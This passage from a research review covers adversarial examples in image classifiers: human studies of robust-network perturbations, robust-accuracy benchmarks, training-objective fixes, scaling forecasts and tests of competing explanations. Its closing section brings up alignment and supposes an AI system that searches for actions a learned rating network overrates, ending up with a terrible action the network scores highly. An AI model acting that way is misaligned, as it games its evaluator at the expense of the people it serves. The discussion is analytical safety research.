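Participants showed the same bias whether the perturbations came from convolutional networks or from self-attention networks, which relate every part of an image to every other part. This makes it less likely that the patterns are artefacts of one network design, a possibility Buckner raised. When participants compared the two kinds, they found the self-attention perturbations more like the target class. These perturbations also contained more edges, so people may be responding partly to slight changes in contours, which they certainly use to recognise objects.

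### Gradients that look like objects

The first evidence that robust features are the ones people use came from pictures of gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shows which changes to an image would most affect a network's answer. This gradient looks like noise for a standard network, but Tsipras and colleagues found that for an adversarially trained network it highlights parts of the image that matter to a person, an effect now called perceptually aligned gradients. They argued that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore changes that people also ignore, which should bring its features closer to human vision.

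Such gradients can also be used to produce images. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, describe using an optimiser to change an image's pixels to maximise the score of a chosen class. With a standard network, the result is generally a grainy version of the original image. With an adversarially trained network, it looks strikingly like the chosen class, as Santurkar and colleagues had shown. Kaur and colleagues found the same under randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier more robust by combining its predictions on many noisy copies of an image. The effect therefore does not require adversarial training.

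However, a network can ignore the same changes that people ignore and still not use the features that people use. The digit classifiers that Tramèr and colleagues called overly robust ignored small perturbations, but they also ignored edits that turned one digit into another. A readable gradient does not identify the cues that people rely on either. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) points out that there are countless meaningful ways to make an image look more like a given class.

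*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) explains the effect by off-manifold robustness, meaning that a model is more stable under changes that lead away from natural images than under changes from one natural image to another. This explanation does not involve how people see. Adversarial training in the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues also turns the attack towards the other class without any information about people. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the field, cautioned that claims about the human alignment of robust models rested mostly on visualisations.

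### Perturbations that change what people see

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) perturbed photographs using ResNet-50 networks, some with standard training and some made robust by adversarial training. They showed each image for 200 milliseconds, and 119 participants sorted the images into nine classes, including dog, bird and crab.

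With an ℓ2 limit of 30, perturbations from a robust network stopped people from choosing the original class about 90% of the time. When the attack targeted a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from the standard network barely affected people's choices, and neither did blending in part of a photograph of the target class, so the robust network's changes must have been much more efficient. The effect hardly depended on viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

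This is strong evidence that people respond to at least some of the features that robust networks use. But the perturbations are large. A length of 30 is ten times the limit used to train the most effective network, and about five times the longest perturbation that the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 allows. At that length, each pixel value typically changes by about 20/255. Many of the perturbed images look like the target class, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense.

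But size alone does not explain the effect. In experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, perturbations limited to 16/255 could be almost as long, at about 28, and people still usually named the original object.

Gaziv and colleagues also found that people typically needed about twice as large a perturbation as a separately trained robust network to show the same disruption. More adversarial training did not always bring a network closer to people. Perturbations from a network trained with a perturbation limit of 3 disrupted human judgements more than those from networks trained with limits of 1 or 10.

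### Changes that a network ignores

A network could respond only to changes that people notice and still ignore others that matter to them. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) started from an image of, say, a cup and searched for images that differed from it as much as possible at a chosen stage of the network but kept the network's "cup" score about the same. If the network ignores only changes that don't matter to people, people should still see a cup in these images.

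Twenty-five participants sorted the resulting images into 12 classes. At every stage tested, images from a network adversarially trained with an ℓ2 limit were easier to recognise than those from a standard network, but the advantage shrank with depth. For the adversarially trained network, images that differed most in their pixels were the easiest to recognise, and those that differed most in a late layer were the hardest. For the standard network, the late-layer images were the easiest.

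Differences in pixels were mostly changes in brightness and contrast, while differences in late layers were often changes in viewpoint or the number of objects. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 limit thus seems to help most with the low-level changes that it directly penalises. The pattern may depend on the norm. Images from a network trained with an ℓ∞ limit remained recognisable at every depth, but this was tested with other robust networks, not people.

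### Images on which robust classifiers disagree

Ordinary photographs are a weak test of whether a network uses human features, because a person and a network may both answer "lion", the person because of the mane and the network because of the dry grass. To expose such differences, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for images that robust classifiers label differently. If two classifiers give an image different labels, at most one can agree with a person.

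Each search assigned class A to one classifier, f, and class B to another, g. It then adjusted the input to BigGAN, a network that generates realistic pictures, to find an image x that minimised

$$-\ln f(A\mid x)-\ln g(B\mid x).$$

This sum is small only if f assigns the image to A and g assigns it to B with equally high confidence. The search used trial and selection instead of gradients, so uninformative gradients could not misdirect it.

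The researchers used four ImageNet classifiers, all adversarially trained at 4/255, with robust accuracies of 42.2% to 62.3% under AutoAttack. The study had 1,008 images, three for each combination of six pairs of classifiers and 56 ordered pairs of classes (such as lion and race car). Sixty participants each judged 168 images, choosing between the two classes that the classifiers had given, and each image received ten judgements.

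Robust features do not seem to be simply the ones people use. If they were, two robust classifiers should share them, and the search should fail or find only images that people also consider ambiguous. The search found images for every combination, and people largely agreed about what the images showed. Participants' choices matched the majority answer of the other nine viewers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. On the images made against it, each classifier matched participants' choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, with 50% expected by chance. The classifiers did no better on images about which all ten people agreed, or when participants said they were certain.

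Part of this result follows from how the images were made. The two classifiers in a pair always give opposite answers, so whenever one agrees with a participant, the other disagrees. The four scores must therefore average about 50%, however well the classifiers do on ordinary photographs. But individual scores could be far from 50%. In simulations by Reznik and colleagues, a classifier whose judgements matched people's scored 85.5% to 87.9%. If one of the four had scored 86% and the others were evenly matched, each of the others would have agreed with people on only 14% of the images that set it against that classifier, and on about 38% overall. The experiment therefore shows that each classifier has serious disagreements with people and that none of the four is clearly closer to them than the rest.

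Classifiers that were not used to make the images give a better estimate of the general gap between robust networks and people. Seventeen other robust networks from RobustBench agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Agreement with participants ranged from 60.7% to 73.2% across the networks and was not significantly higher for those with higher robust accuracy. But the images were chosen because robust classifiers disagree about them, so the gap on ordinary photographs is probably smaller.

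The experiment included no standard networks for comparison, so it does not show that adversarial training fails to make networks more human. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte in which people tended to agree with robust networks rather than non-robust ones on small images. The result is also consistent with the classifiers being robust in the sense they were trained for. Adversarial training requires stability only within a small distance of the training images, and these pictures did not have to be that close to any photograph.

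A person and a network can also disagree about an image while using the same features. BigGAN made each picture by blending two classes, so a picture might have the mane of a lion and the outline of a car. Both could use the mane and the outline but weight them differently. The experiment shows directly that robust networks draw the boundaries between classes differently from people, but it is weaker evidence that they rely on features people don't recognise.

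### Human-likeness and robustness across many networks

If robustness came from using human features, networks that resemble people more should also resist attacks better. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared 118 networks using 106 benchmarks from the Brain-Score library. Some compare a network's internal activity with recordings from primate brains, others compare its answers with human behaviour, and the rest measure performance on difficult images.

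Networks' average similarity to brain recordings only weakly predicted their robustness, explaining at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under AutoAttack. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1%, and only at the smallest of three perturbation limits. At the two larger limits, many of the behavioural benchmarks were negatively correlated with robust accuracy. The best individual predictors were benchmarks of texture and shape, such as whether a network classifies an object by its shape when its texture suggests another class.

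Hoak and colleagues used perturbation limits of only 0.25/255 to 1/255, so that the networks' robust accuracies would differ enough to compare. The correlations may differ at larger limits, but the measured ones fit poorly with the idea that robustness and human-likeness are the same property. Salvatore and colleagues found that even highly robust networks had perceptual manifolds with far more dimensions than they estimate for people.

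### Small patterns inside larger ones

Brittle and robust features may overlap, although all of these tests treat them as separate. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon suggest that many brittle features respond to small parts of patterns that people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or the texture of a dog's nose. A robust feature might respond to the whole animal. An attacker can alter the whiskers more easily than the whole animal, and the alteration would look like meaningless noise on its own.

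To test this, they trained networks on perturbed images with the attacker's labels, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, so that mainly brittle features predicted the label. They then tested the networks on images rewritten to contain the features of an adversarially trained network. If brittle features were unrelated to robust ones, the networks should score no better than chance, which is 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The table gives their accuracies in per cent. The last three columns show the ℓ2 limit used to train the robust network behind the rewritten images.

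| Training images | Ordinary test images | Rewritten, ε = 0.25 | Rewritten, ε = 0.5 | Rewritten, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.1 | 75.1 | 69.2 | 56.3 |
| Perturbed, random targets | 46.8 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.4 |
| Perturbed, each class always given the same wrong label | 21.9 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 13.2 |

With random targets, the networks scored about twice the level of guessing. Some of that could come from the leakage of robust features that Goh measured. The labels used for the last row rule out this leakage, as in the fixed-shift experiment, and the scores there are still above 10%, but only by three or four points. Springer and colleagues treat these scores as a lower bound because the misleading robust features work against the brittle ones.

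The conclusion also depends on how well the rewriting works. If the rewritten images contain brittle patterns unrelated to the robust ones, a network could use those instead. Crawford and colleagues found that networks trained on such images do go back to brittle features, but, much like Springer and colleagues, they proposed that this happens because robust features are partly made of brittle ones.

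The transfer of adversarial examples also supports this. If different networks rely on different small parts of the same large patterns, an attack on one network's parts will often miss another's, and an attack on the larger pattern should transfer better. Springer and colleagues found that targeted attacks made on a standard network hardly transferred to networks with other designs, while attacks made on a very slightly robust one, trained with an ℓ2 limit of about 1/16, transferred far more often. Transfer declined again when the source network was much more robust.

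If this account is right, a feature can be both brittle and human in origin, which would fit the weak biases that Veerabadran and colleagues measured. However, Springer and colleagues did not test whether people recognise these small patterns in isolation.

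## What changing the objective achieves, and what it means for robustness research

If brittle features are small parts of robust ones, researchers may never be able to remove them cleanly from the training images. But they can change the training objective, which has produced far more robust networks than changing the images has. The best network still misclassifies about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images.

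### Current robust accuracy

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the network that leads the CIFAR-10 table on RobustBench. During training it processed 500 million images, as many as in 10,000 passes through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs. About seven in eight were made by image generators, drawn from a set of 300 million different pictures. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. For ImageNet, Croce and colleagues list a Swin-L, a large transformer, as the most robust network, but don't report its training compute.

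| Data set and budget | Network and training | Unmodified images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial, best without added images | 86.10% | 58.09% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Standard ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |
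| ImageNet, 4/255 | Adversarial ResNet-50 (2020) | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Adversarial Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |

*VanillaBench* gives the most robust CIFAR-10 model an accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack. That model adds a component to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues that suppresses small variations in its features. An attack that works around this component lowered the accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network.

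Extra training images account for much of the progress. The leading network beats the best one trained without them by 15.6 points, although it is also larger. By comparison, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports scores between 43.50% and 50.02% under PGD for five versions of adversarial training on the same ResNet-18. The choice of version seems to matter less than the number of images. According to the thesis, learning to withstand a worst-case attacker can also require arbitrarily more examples than ordinary learning.

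If brittle features add accuracy, robust networks should remain less accurate than standard ones on unmodified images, however much data they have. The best robust network is now only 1.1 points behind the standard one in the table, compared with 7.6 points for the network of Mądry and colleagues. But that comparison favours the robust network, which is larger and had 6,000 times as many different images to learn from. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%. The Swin-L beats a standard ResNet-50 on unmodified photographs, but it is also a much bigger network. The gap in accuracy has shrunk with scale, but nobody has yet shown that it disappears.

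### Stability against most perturbations is not enough

A training objective can reward stability under most perturbations rather than under the worst one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes an experiment in which a network is trained to classify images correctly under all but a small share ρ of the random perturbations within the budget. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, this barely reduced accuracy on unmodified images, which was 93.82%. For 88.55% of test images, the network was correct under at least 99% of random perturbations, compared with 79.17% after standard training and 82.32% after adversarial training. But PGD attacks reduced its accuracy to 0.71%, compared with 1.25% for the standard network.

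A calculation for two Gaussian classes in d dimensions explains how this can happen. Suppose the class centres are μ and −μ, and perturbations have an ℓ2 length of at most ε. Withstanding every perturbation is like classifying unperturbed inputs after each class centre has moved a distance ε towards the other. If the classifier may fail on a share ρ of perturbations, the equivalent move is only $v_\rho$. This is the distance from the centre of a ball of radius ε to a flat cut that leaves a share ρ of the ball's volume on the far side. In high dimensions, nearly all the ball's volume is close to any flat cut through its centre, so $v_\rho$ can be much smaller than ε. With d = 3,072 and ρ = 1%, it is about 0.042ε.

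A classifier can therefore tolerate 99% of random perturbations but withstand a worst-case attacker only up to about 4% of the perturbation budget. The drop in accuracy shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for any ρ above zero, but does not shrink at ρ = 0. Adversarial robustness requires an objective that specifically penalises the rare harmful directions.

### Penalising the slope of the loss

Adversarial training finds those directions by running an attack at every step. A cheaper method penalises the input gradient, which shows how steeply the loss rises as the pixels change. For a small ℓ∞ budget,

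$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;\approx\;L(\theta,x,y)+\varepsilon\,\big\|\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)\big\|_1 ,$$

where the last term adds up the absolute slopes for all the pixel values. Take the linear classifier with 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and starting log-odds of 0.5. Its loss is 0.47 on the unmodified image, and the formula predicts 0.84 under the worst perturbation at 8/255. The true value is 0.95, because the loss curves upwards.

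In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues (2024) penalise this gradient on unmodified photographs. Croce and colleagues list two ImageNet networks from that paper. The table compares these two networks with the most robust networks of the same design that one research group adversarially pretrained and trained.

| Design | Method | Unmodified images | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
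|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | Gradient penalty | 79.36% | 53.82% |
| Swin-L | Adversarial training | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| Swin-B | Gradient penalty | 77.76% | 51.56% |
| Swin-B | Adversarial training | 76.62% | 55.90% |

The penalty gives about nine-tenths of the robust accuracy of adversarial training and slightly better accuracy on unmodified images. Most of the benefit of adversarial training can therefore come from directly penalizing the slope of the loss around ordinary photographs. This is good evidence that the lack of such a penalty in the standard objective matters. It does not rule out the features explanation, because the penalty also discourages a network from using features that small changes can reverse.

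### An attack that aims at the wrong quantity

The attack step in adversarial training looks for the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy, but that perturbation need not cause a mistake. This flaw could explain why adversarial training leaves so many errors.

Cross-entropy is a sensible substitute for the error rate when training the network. A misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, because the correct class has a probability of at most one half. A low average loss therefore guarantees few errors. But the attacker needs a high loss to guarantee an error, and with cross-entropy it doesn't. The table extends the ten-class example from *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* to 1,000 classes, where the problem is worse.

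| Output after the perturbation | Correct class | Strongest rival | Cross-entropy | Rival's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly even over 10 classes | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | −0.01 |
| Nearly even over 1,000 classes | 0.0011 | 0.0010 | 6.81 | −0.0001 |
| Split between two classes | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | +0.02 |

An attacker who maximises the rival's lead instead of cross-entropy chooses the third output, the only one that is wrong. The proposed remedy uses that lead, computed from the class scores f:

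$$M_j(x+\delta)=f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta).$$

The network makes an error exactly when the lead $M_j$ is positive for some wrong class $j$. The attacker searches for the perturbation that maximises $M_j$ for each wrong class in turn and keeps the one with the largest lead. The network then trains on that perturbed image with ordinary cross-entropy. The attacker and the network now optimise different quantities, which explains the title of Robey, Pappas and colleagues' 2023 paper, *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. The method takes a lot of computation because it needs nine searches for every CIFAR-10 image and 999 for every ImageNet image, and it trains on only one of the results.

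Networks trained this way were about as robust as ordinary adversarially trained ones. They also avoided robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images falls late in training while it keeps rising on the training images. If the mismatch were a major reason networks stay brittle, correcting it should have raised robust accuracy more clearly. The mismatch seems to explain robust overfitting, but little of the gap that remains at the end of training.

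### Starting from a standard network

Standard training is also a useful preparation for adversarial training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, replaced the first 20 of 100 passes of adversarial training with standard training, which cut training time by about 17%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unmodified images rose from 70.16% to 72.97%, while accuracy under AutoAttack hardly changed, from 36.23% to 36.21%. Most of the robustness appeared within a few passes of switching to adversarial training.

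When the first phase, standard training, was extended to half of the passes, robust accuracy fell from 40.13% to 36.8%, and accuracy on unmodified images also fell. The method also slightly lowered accuracy under AutoAttack on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of the data set.

The quick recovery suggests that adversarial training can reuse much of what the network has already learned. That fits the proposal by Springer and colleagues that brittle and robust features are built from the same patterns. If standard training mostly taught features that are useless for robustness, the first 20 passes should have been wasted. But any sensible training may give a network a better starting point than random weights. Starting from a network trained on an unrelated task would help to separate these possibilities. These networks were also only about half as robust as the leading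 one, so the benefit may not carry over to much larger training runs.

### Whether scale will close the gap

Since more images and larger networks have helped so much, Bartoldson and colleagues tried to forecast how far they could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality, then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

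$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+F)^{\kappa}.$$

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. F is a standard score for generated images, which is zero when their statistics match those of real ones. The other letters are constants the researchers estimated from the training runs. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the last remains.

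The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% with perfect generated images. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many as the record network used. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time about 3,000 years. They conclude that progress needs better algorithms and network designs.

The ceiling depends heavily on the choice of formula. For one of the better image generators, one formula gives a minimum loss of 0.56. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simpler curve with no minimum, which predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, below the first formula's minimum. That is about 40,000 times the compute of the largest run used in the fits, too far beyond the measurements to tell which curve is right.

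A small study of human performance gives the ceiling some independent support. AutoAttack produced 2,629 images that the record network misclassified. Three members of the research team labelled them and got about 64% right on average. If we assume they would have labelled the other 7,371 test images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

In 727 of the images, the original class was no longer recognisable by the study's rule. An image counted as valid if one person gave the original label with high confidence, or if two of the four judges (three people and the AI model GPT-4) gave it. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. One attacked picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to them.

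RobustBench lets attacks change each pixel value by up to 8/255, on the assumption that such changes preserve the true label. When the attack targets the record network, that assumption fails for about 7% of the test set, so a perfect score would require a classifier to disagree with people on those images. Excluding them, the network reaches 79.49% accuracy and estimated human accuracy is 96.46%, which still leaves a gap of about 17 points.

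The human estimate is rough because the judges were few, knew the research, and mislabelled more than a tenth of the same pictures even before the attack. The attack was also aimed at the network, so one designed to fool people might fool them more often. The close match between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling could be a coincidence, because the human figure depends on which network the attacker targets. A more stable network might force the attacker to make changes that people notice more, which would lower the human figure.

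Nearly two years later, in April 2026, the record network still led the RobustBench table. Given the forecast, we would expect this if further scaling is impractical, but we can't tell from a leaderboard whether anyone tried a much larger run.

### Changes outside the budget

Adversarial training rewards stability only against the changes it includes. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows an attacker to change a single value in a picture by 127/255, sixteen times the usual ℓ∞ limit. Fog changes most of the values by large amounts, so it exceeds both budgets, but people can still recognise the object.

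Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy simulated fog. The standard network was 74.4% accurate, while three networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. One explanation is that adversarial training shifts a network towards broad patterns of light and dark, which fog washes out. A small change to every pixel can erase fine detail but hardly affects these broad patterns, so training against such changes favours them.

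Fog is an unusually bad case for adversarial training, which helps on average across the corruptions in the CIFAR-10 benchmark. A standard network scores 73.46% on that benchmark, while a large network trained against ℓ∞ attacks scores 82.82% and its ℓ2 counterpart scores 88.23%. The large networks also had extra training data. On the ImageNet version, an ℓ∞-trained network scores 36.09%, lower than a standard ResNet-50 at 39.48%.

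Designers can extend the objective to cover more kinds of perturbation, but they have to think of each one first. This limits the remedy whichever explanation of adversarial examples is right. Training against perturbations measured in one norm can also leave a network dependent on features that are brittle under another.

### What each diagnosis recommends

The competing explanations suggest different research programmes. Each makes a prediction that could fail.

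| Suspected cause | Remedy | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive, brittle features in the data | Filter or rewrite the training images | Standard training stays brittle on realistic images whose only class cues are large and known |
| An objective that ignores the worst case | Train on attacked images or penalise the slope of the loss | Standard training on ordinary photographs matches adversarial training at 8/255 |
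| Labels that let a network merge distinct cues | Label subclasses or parts of objects | Finer labels on the same photographs bring no gain under AutoAttack |
| Interference between overlapping features | Widen layers or penalise overlap | Overlap falls throughout a network that keeps the same features, but robust accuracy does not rise |
| Confident regions that fill the input space | Train networks to withhold confidence from most inputs | The regions shrink without adversarial training, but robust accuracy does not rise |

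Filtering has the weakest results at the usual budget of 8/255, where standard training on filtered photographs gives almost no robustness. Its defenders can argue that the filter may leave brittle patterns behind. Researchers could avoid this problem by using computer graphics to render objects whose classes differ only in chosen shapes and colours, with lighting and background unrelated to the class. If standard training on these images produced stable networks, the features explanation would have the clear evidence it now lacks. Brittle networks would show that brittleness can arise without predictive brittle features in the data, even on fairly realistic images.

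Changing the objective works best in practice, but its success is weak evidence about the original cause because it is consistent with every explanation in the table. The accuracy of robust networks on unmodified images is more informative. A fair test would train a standard and a robust network of the same design on the same hundreds of millions of images, and measure whether the gap in this accuracy closes as both networks grow. Replacing cross-entropy with another loss averaged over unmodified images looks less promising, since stronger attacks broke the best-known attempts.

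The case for finer labels can be tested numerically. In the theorems on feature averaging, the perturbation needed to fool a network is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of clusters it merges. If researchers built one two-class task from 100 ImageNet classes and another from all 1,000, with similar images and networks, a perturbation about a third as large should fool the second network. Networks trained on the original class names should lose much less robustness when the number of classes rises from 100 to 1,000. If the required perturbation hardly changed with the number of merged classes, feature averaging would be an unlikely cause of brittleness in networks that classify photographs.

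The effect of reducing interference is harder to test, because widening a layer may lead the network to store more features there. An experiment would need to measure the overlap between features directly and check that the network still represents the same features. Otherwise, a gain in robustness could come from dropping fragile features, which the features explanation also predicts.

Salvatore and colleagues make the boldest prediction, that no network can be robust until the regions of inputs it confidently assigns to each class have about as few dimensions as human categories do. Even their most robust networks have regions with far more dimensions than that. They found signs of agreement with human perception only in the most robust networks, and only for the few classes whose regions had the fewest dimensions. A network that matched people's robustness while its regions stayed high-dimensional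 would refute the prediction. An easy first experiment would be to train a standard network to give low confidence to noise and other meaningless images, then measure the dimension of its regions and its robust accuracy.

Several remedies could be right, and the best one may depend on the size of the attack. Crawford and colleagues found adversarial bugs mainly at small perturbation budgets, which is also where sharpness-aware minimisation helps. Reporting results at only one budget can therefore make a remedy appear to fix a problem it does not affect. Testing several budgets and checking how well the successful attacks transfer between models would show which kind of weakness a method has removed.

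### What adversarial examples suggest about shared concepts

Adversarial examples have also figured in debates about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. One debate concerns John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different learning systems will arrive at similar high-level concepts, plausibly including "tree", because those concepts summarise the information useful for prediction. If the hypothesis is right, a capable AI system should already have many of the concepts people care about, which should make it easier to specify a goal in terms of them.

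If the features explanation is right, learning systems may converge on concepts that people don't share. In the relabelling experiments, networks learned patterns that predict the class of new photographs but apparently mean nothing to people, and different networks often learned the same patterns. This would also make it harder for researchers to explain the inner workings of networks in intuitive terms, because some of what a network uses might have no intuitive description.

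People who read the evidence this way rely mainly on the relabelling experiments. The transfer of adversarial examples between networks is weaker evidence on its own, since networks trained on the same task might share flaws. The drop in accuracy from adversarial training is also ambiguous, because any strong constraint on training might lower accuracy.

Supporters of the hypothesis reply that image classifiers learn from still photographs with short labels, whereas people learn from moving scenes they can explore, and that different evidence can lead to different concepts. Networks might also pass through a middle stage in which they can find useful patterns but do not yet have the concepts people use. On this view, more capable models with richer training should become less brittle without special measures to make them robust. There is little sign of this so far, since changes of at most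 4/255 still fool models that can discuss a picture.

If the training objective causes adversarial examples, they are weaker evidence that networks and people use different concepts. The theorems on feature averaging describe networks that could use only cues people recognise and still be easy to fool, because of how they add the cues together. Such a network might represent ears and fur much as people do, and fail only on inputs chosen to exploit how it combines those cues. Better objectives also seem to bring networks somewhat closer to human perception. Gaziv and colleagues used robust networks to make perturbations that changed what people saw, although Reznik and colleagues found that robust classifiers still disagree with people about many clear images.

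This is less reassuring for safety than it sounds. Suppose an AI system chooses its actions by searching for the one a trained network rates most highly. The search has the same effect as an attack, because it favours actions that the network overrates. Even if the network had the right concept and rated ordinary actions accurately, it could still give a high rating to a terrible action that the search found.

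Adversarial training is hard to apply to that problem because it requires a set of permitted changes and the correct answer for each changed input. For photographs, a small limit on pixel changes provides both, except for the invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found. Nobody has a comparable rule for plans or actions, where a small change in wording can turn a good plan into a bad one. Salvatore and colleagues regard adversarial examples as a warm-up problem for alignment, and warn that ensuring good behaviour across all possible images and texts may be harder still. Their measurements are of image models, so the results support the comparison with alignment only as an analogy.
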